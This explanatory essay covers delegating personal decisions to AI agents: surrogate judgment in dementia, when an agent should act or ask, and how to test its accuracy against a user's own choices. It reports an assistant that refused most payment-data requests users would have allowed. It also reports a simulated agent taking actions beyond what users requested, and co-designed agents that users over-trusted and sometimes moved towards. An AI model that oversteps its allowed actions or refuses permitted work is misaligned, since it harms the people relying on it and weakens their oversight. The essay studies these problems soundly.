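By her later values: (0.2 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.56

A woman facing paralysis should refuse a ventilator according to her present values but accept it according to her later ones. Villiger argues that AI can't predict what her life would be like or how her values would change, partly because the data needed to predict such values often doesn't exist. That seems too pessimistic about what paralysis would be like for her, since other people have lived with it and can report how their views changed. But even a perfect forecast of her later values wouldn't settle which values should count. Under substituted judgment, a surrogate would normally use the values she had before losing capacity, which is a decision about whose view has authority rather than a discovery about what she wants.

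### Should earlier or present wishes rule in dementia?

Dementia can change a patient's values before a surrogate has to decide for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who identifies with her intellect and writes an advance directive saying that she doesn't want her life prolonged if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect. She enjoys gardening and music, and nothing about her suggests that she wants to die. If she gets pneumonia, her surrogate must choose between following the directive and having her treated.

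Ronald Dworkin would follow the directive. He thinks autonomy requires the ability to act from genuine preferences, convictions or a sense of self. A person can still have this ability when she can no longer manage complicated medical decisions. But once she has lost it completely, her earlier wishes take priority, because she formed them when she could still run her own life.

Agnieszka Jaworska replies that Dworkin combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values, though dementia often separates them. A patient may be too confused to act on her values but still have some, such as love for her family or a belief in helping others. Jaworska argues that as long as the patient can still value things, her present values should guide her care, because a surrogate can supply the practical competence she has lost. This view explains better than Dworkin's why a surrogate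 should take a confused patient seriously, but it requires someone to distinguish the patient's values from her passing desires when she may not be able to explain herself.

Other critics argue that whoever decides should consider only the patient's present and future, since treatment can't affect her past. That argument is persuasive when she is visibly enjoying her life. It is less helpful for a permanently unconscious patient, who has no present wishes to weigh against her earlier ones. The law first developed advance directives for such patients.

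The public doesn't divide this way. In the survey by Nicholas and colleagues, the imaginary patient with dementia was unconscious, so respondents who overruled a request for life-extending treatment can't have weighed it against the patient's present enjoyment.

A person can reduce the uncertainty by writing down whether a surrogate may set her directive aside if she later seems happy. If she allows this, Dworkin has no reason to object to treating her, since her earlier self gave permission. If she forbids it, the dispute remains, because Jaworska can reply that the refusal is just another earlier wish and has no more authority than the directive.

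## When is enough known about a person to hand over a decision?

A person can compare an AI agent's decisions with the ones they would make. An imperfect model of the person is enough, as long as delegating that kind of decision leaves them better off.

### Delegating to someone with different values

People often delegate to others who don't share their values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay and a doctor who spends less time on a case than the patient would like. The client and the patient still do better than they would alone, because the delegate is more competent. Shared values therefore can't be the only test for delegating to an AI.

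In their model, delegation also depends on the accuracy of the delegate's beliefs about the world and on its reach, meaning which options and problems it has access to. A delegate that knows a traveller's tastes perfectly is little use if it is wrong about which flights still have seats. But if it can search hundreds of flights, it may find him a better one than he would have found himself, even if it slightly misjudges his tastes.

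One of their examples shows how values and accuracy trade off. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get 0. If she decides alone, she should open it, because she would get 2 on average. Bob has learned one value that is not in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would open the box unless he knew it didn't contain the 8, and she would get about 2.33 on average.

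But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is 4 higher than Alice's half the time and 3 lower the other half, so he sometimes opens boxes she would want closed and leaves others she would want opened. With Bob deciding, Alice averages about 1.92. His information is worth 0.33 to her and his different interests cost her 0.42, so she should decide for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalises missed gains, which leads to the same conclusion.)

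In another example, Alice and Bob have the same aims and beliefs, but Alice can choose from three boxes, while Bob can choose from those three and two better ones. Choosing at random from the boxes available to them, Alice would get 0.67 on average and Bob 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob kept 1 for himself each time. Greater access can also make things worse, since an agent with access to a bank account can do more damage than one that only makes recommendations.

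Handing over every possible decision is much harder to justify than handing over one kind. Even if Bob shares Alice's values, she needs what the paper calls total trust. This means that whenever she learns Bob expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she must expect it to be worth at least that much. If Bob's values might differ from Alice's, the two sets of values must also be almost perfectly aligned. Alice can accept much more disagreement if she delegates only one kind of decision, because then she only needs Bob to do better on average across the decisions he is likely to face.

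The model assumes that both sides have definite preferences and always maximise expected value, which is not true of people who contradict themselves on close decisions. It also doesn't measure how well a particular agent knows a particular person.

### When to act and when to ask

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can ask. Let p be the probability that the agent's choice matches what the person would choose. The agent should act without asking if

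(1 − p) × cost of error < cost of asking

Suppose the probability p that the agent chooses correctly is 0.8, and answering a question costs the person $2 in time and distraction. If a wrong choice costs $5, the expected loss from acting without asking is 0.2 × $5 = $1, so the agent should act. If a wrong choice costs $50, the expected loss is $10, so the agent should ask. To act without asking in the second case, it would need p to be above 1 − 2/50, or 96%.

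Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) derive this rule for voice assistants in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, starting from an older result about when a classifier should decline to answer. They define the cost of an error to include both the lost benefit of the right action and any damage, which grows with how hard the action is to undo. A hotel booking with free cancellation might cost $5 to get wrong and a non-refundable one $200, so an agent should treat them differently even if it is equally sure about both.

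A fixed threshold, such as acting whenever the agent is 90% sure, doesn't account for that difference. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that weighs the expected gain from each question against the effort of answering it. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives on four kinds of task, including flight booking.

People misread questions and sometimes misstate what they want, which the simple rule ignores. If the person's answer is right with probability r and the agent's guess is right with probability p, the agent should act without asking when (r − p) × cost of error is below the cost of asking. With r at 0.95, asking about the $50 choice saves 0.15 × $50 = $7.50 instead of $10, still more than the $2 cost of asking. If p is as high as r, asking is pointless because the answer would be no more reliable than the agent's guess.

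A question is also useless if no answer would change the decision. An agent needn't ask whether the traveller minds early starts if every flight he can afford leaves after nine. *From Questions to Decisions*, a benchmark published in 2026, scores agents on recognising such questions. It uses an optimisation program to calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan.

Sometimes the agent can find the answer without asking the person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search before asking, and finds that it should search for longer when the penalty for asking is higher. In one example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

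Language models don't reliably make this judgement on their own. Latif and colleagues cite a benchmark that pairs each task with a nearly identical one that the agent should not carry out. The best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly only 59.5% of the time. Their own system adds a separate step that decides whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. On recorded audio, this cut the share of overheard talk that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. It still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming people answered its questions successfully. Developers would probably do better to use a rule calculated outside the language model than to tell the model to be careful.

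### Estimating p from the person's own cases

The most direct way to estimate p is to have the agent predict answers that the person has given but the agent hasn't seen. If it gets 16 out of 20 right, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% interval, a range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 58% to 92%. This range includes the 68% reported for surrogates, so the result doesn't show that the agent is more accurate than they are. The table shows how the interval narrows with more cases.

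| Held-out cases | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

An agent that is right 80% of the time would need about 60 cases to rule out a true accuracy of 68%. But the 68% figure comes from medical scenarios, so it is fairer to compare a shopping or travel agent with a fixed guess on the same cases. If the person picked the cheaper option in 15 of 20 cases, an agent that gets 16 right is barely better than always guessing the cheaper option.

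A small test can still be enough to decide whether the agent should ask. If asking costs $2, an agent that is 58% accurate should ask when an error would cost more than about $4.76, and one that is 92% accurate should ask when an error would cost more than $25. So 20 cases are enough to conclude that the agent should ask about the $50 choice, and almost enough to let it make the $5 choice alone.

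A small test can't show that an agent is accurate enough to make expensive decisions. The $50 choice requires at least 96% accuracy, and to show that with 95% confidence, the agent would have to get 74 cases right in a row. Few people will answer that many questions about one kind of purchase, so when mistakes are expensive, the sensible default is usually for the agent to ask the person before deciding.

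An overall score can also hide large differences between types of decision. Suppose an agent gets 86 of 90 grocery choices right but only 5 of 10 travel choices. Its overall accuracy is 91%, so if a mistake costs $15, the expected loss per choice is 0.09 × $15 = $1.35, and the rule seems to allow it to act. For travel, however, the expected loss is 0.5 × $15 = $7.50, so it should ask.

Some choices are easier to predict than others, even within one type, so ideally the agent would estimate p for each decision. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. If an agent reports 97% confidence in choices it gets right 80% of the time, it will estimate the expected loss on a $50 decision at $1.50 and act, when the expected loss is actually $10. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) concludes that calibrated probabilities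 are key to getting agents to weigh such costs sensibly.

An agent can be calibrated without any information about the individual if it always reports the base rate. Checking calibration also takes many cases, because 20 answers spread over five confidence levels leave an average of only four per level.

### An agent that acts only when confident

Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a system that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data, such as a passport number needed for a flight booking. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. For each request, participants could choose to always share the data, never share it, or decide now and be asked again next time. The system combined a language model that saw the user's earlier decisions with a method that finds other users who decide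 similarly.

The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. About 69% of the decisions were to share, so it was about 16 percentage points more accurate than always guessing "share". With no record of the user's past decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always guessing "share". Accuracy rose to 77.7% when the system had decisions from one to four earlier requests, each of which could involve several pieces of data.

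When Wu and colleagues let the assistant decide only if its confidence was above a strict threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left 74.1% of the decisions to the user. Out of 1,000 decisions, this cautious version would make 259 and get about 15 wrong, while the version that decides everything would get 149 wrong. The assistant would therefore have been right on about 82% of the decisions it left to the user. Asking the user 741 questions to avoid the extra errors is probably not worthwhile for decisions about a hobby, but it may be for a bank account number, where a mistake could do more harm.

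Accuracy ranged from 100% for hobbies and interests to 59.1% for payment details, where the assistant was mostly too cautious and refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. A single value of p for "sharing data" would be badly wrong for both types of data.

The test was also easier than real use would be. Wu and colleagues scored the system only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of participants' choices on average. In the other 55%, people wanted the assistant to ask again, and we don't know how well the system would have predicted their decisions in those cases. A system that predicted users' decisions perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. When the assistant wrongly presented unnecessary data as necessary, people agreed to share it 78% of the time.

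### Does helping to build an agent breed too much trust?

People may skip testing an agent if they helped design it and feel that it knows them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to build agents to represent them in household energy decisions. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey about their values, personality and home. In an interview of about an hour, each person corrected the description, answered several energy scenarios and saw the agent's answers. If the two sets of answers differed too much, Fell and the participant revised the description.

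Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when people and their agents separately answered five new scenarios, agreement ranged from almost complete to almost none. The agents did best when most people gave similar answers, which is when knowing the individual matters least.

The agents' mistakes also had a pattern. They were never neutral about a proposal, though some people were. One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the user against. Opponents worried about needing the car urgently, which the interviews hadn't covered. When the agents lacked such details, they tended to fall back on "core values", the kind of general statement that also predicts medical choices poorly.

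Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen the agent succeed, because they had corrected it when it failed. They may also have liked it more because they had helped make it, or read flattering generalities as insights about themselves. Several preferred the agent's answer to their own, and some changed their minds to match it. Agreement between a person and the agent can therefore increase because the person's views have moved towards the agent's.

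The study had no comparison group of people who didn't help build their agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Some of the mismatch may also arise because people have no settled views on unfamiliar questions. But the participants rated their agents without seeing the results on the new scenarios, and those ratings were clearly a poor substitute for testing the agents. Fell suggests presenting such an agent as a well-informed adviser instead of a copy of the user, and restricting it to areas where it has shown good alignment.

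### What people would let an agent do

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* surveyed more than a thousand people in several regions of the world. About eight in ten wanted an agent to ask first when the stakes were high, such as when handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if that made the agent slower. Among people who used AI daily for work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it made a mistake.

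People who have had time to discuss the subject seem to agree. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum described in Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards such as approval before an action became final. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), they also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them directly instead of guessing from their location or language. (Meta was one of the companies that worked with Stanford on the forum.)

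Asking people for approval does little to protect them if they approve whatever the agent proposes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

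The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that reviewed everything. Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The day was simulated and nobody lost real money, so people may have been less careful than usual. Even so, an agent's designer can't assume that a user who approves an action has thought about it.

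### A worked example for a household agent

Suppose Nadia lives with her partner and young son and wants an agent to buy groceries, manage the heating and book family trips. The procedure below combines findings from separate studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

Nadia starts with limits. The agent may not spend more than $150 on one purchase, give card details to a new seller or let the living room fall below 18°C while her son is at home. She forbids these outright because "ask" rules gave Yan's participants little protection. We can only infer that firm limits would have protected them better, since so few of them chose any. Anthropic's market gives some support for setting limits as numbers, because sellers' asking prices affected the outcome more than instructions to bargain hard.

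Next she answers concrete trade-off cases, 30 for each type of decision. In one, adapted from Fell's scenarios, she would get $10 for letting her electricity supplier turn her heating down by two degrees for up to two hours a day over two weeks. If she accepts, her son might also have a cold in the next case. In others, she decides whether to wait two more days for a delivery to save $4, or whether to take a 5 a.m. flight to save $90. At 20 seconds each, the 90 cases take half an hour.

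The agent learns from ten cases of each type and is tested on the other 20. There is good evidence that concrete cases predict similar choices better than general values do. Ten is a guess based on the experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy stopped improving after about ten examples. The teaching cases should include hard ones, which reveal more about her. The test cases should resemble an ordinary month, because p has to describe the decisions the agent will face.

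Nadia then states a principle: "Save money when it only inconveniences me, but not when it makes my son uncomfortable." This could stop the agent from concluding that she simply dislikes cold rooms, the kind of mistake models often made in the Deep Value Benchmark. It is an inference that adding a principle to ten good examples makes a household agent more accurate.

For the held-out test, Nadia answers before seeing the agent's predictions, so they can't sway her. Her partner should answer the same cases separately, because the agent acts for both of them, whereas Fell's agents represented only individuals. If the two disagree about a kind of decision, the agent should ask. The table shows invented results for Nadia, with each question costing her $2. The range of expected losses comes from the 95% interval for the agent's accuracy.

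| Type of decision | Right out of 20 | Cost of a typical mistake | Expected loss (range) | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 18 | $4 | $0.40 ($0.10 to $1.20) | Acts |
| Heating | 15 | $6 | $1.50 ($0.70 to $2.80) | Asks for now |
| Travel | 14 | $80 | $24 ($12 to $42) | Asks |

The heating result is too uncertain to settle the matter. Nadia could let the agent act, since its expected loss is below $2, but she decides to have it ask her first for a month. If it records a prediction before each answer, her answers become new test cases. The method of testing is well established and the arithmetic is sound, but we are inferring that an agent that matches her answers to imagined cases will also make real decisions she is happy with.

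The test also identifies most of the matters the agent should ask about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always get approval for irreversible actions, and be more careful with actions that affect other people or that they haven't taken before. Nadia therefore adds non-refundable bookings, messages to her son's school and any new kind of contract to the list. This design advice is sensible, but no trial has tested it. Surveys show that people want to approve important actions, and Sudore and Fried similarly want patients and surrogates to make some decisions only when they arise. Keeping the list short and having the agent point out anything Nadia didn't request might stop her from approving everything automatically, but that is also an inference.

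Finally, Nadia lists events after which the agent must ask again: a new baby, an illness, a change in income, a move or a new electricity tariff. She adds a yearly check, and another if she reverses three of the agent's decisions in a month. The choice of events and the number three are judgement calls. Medical studies show that preferences can change, but some reversals are only slips, so she should repeat a few old cases before deciding that her preferences have changed. She should also rerun the held-out test when the company replaces the underlying model, because different models can act differently on the same information about her.
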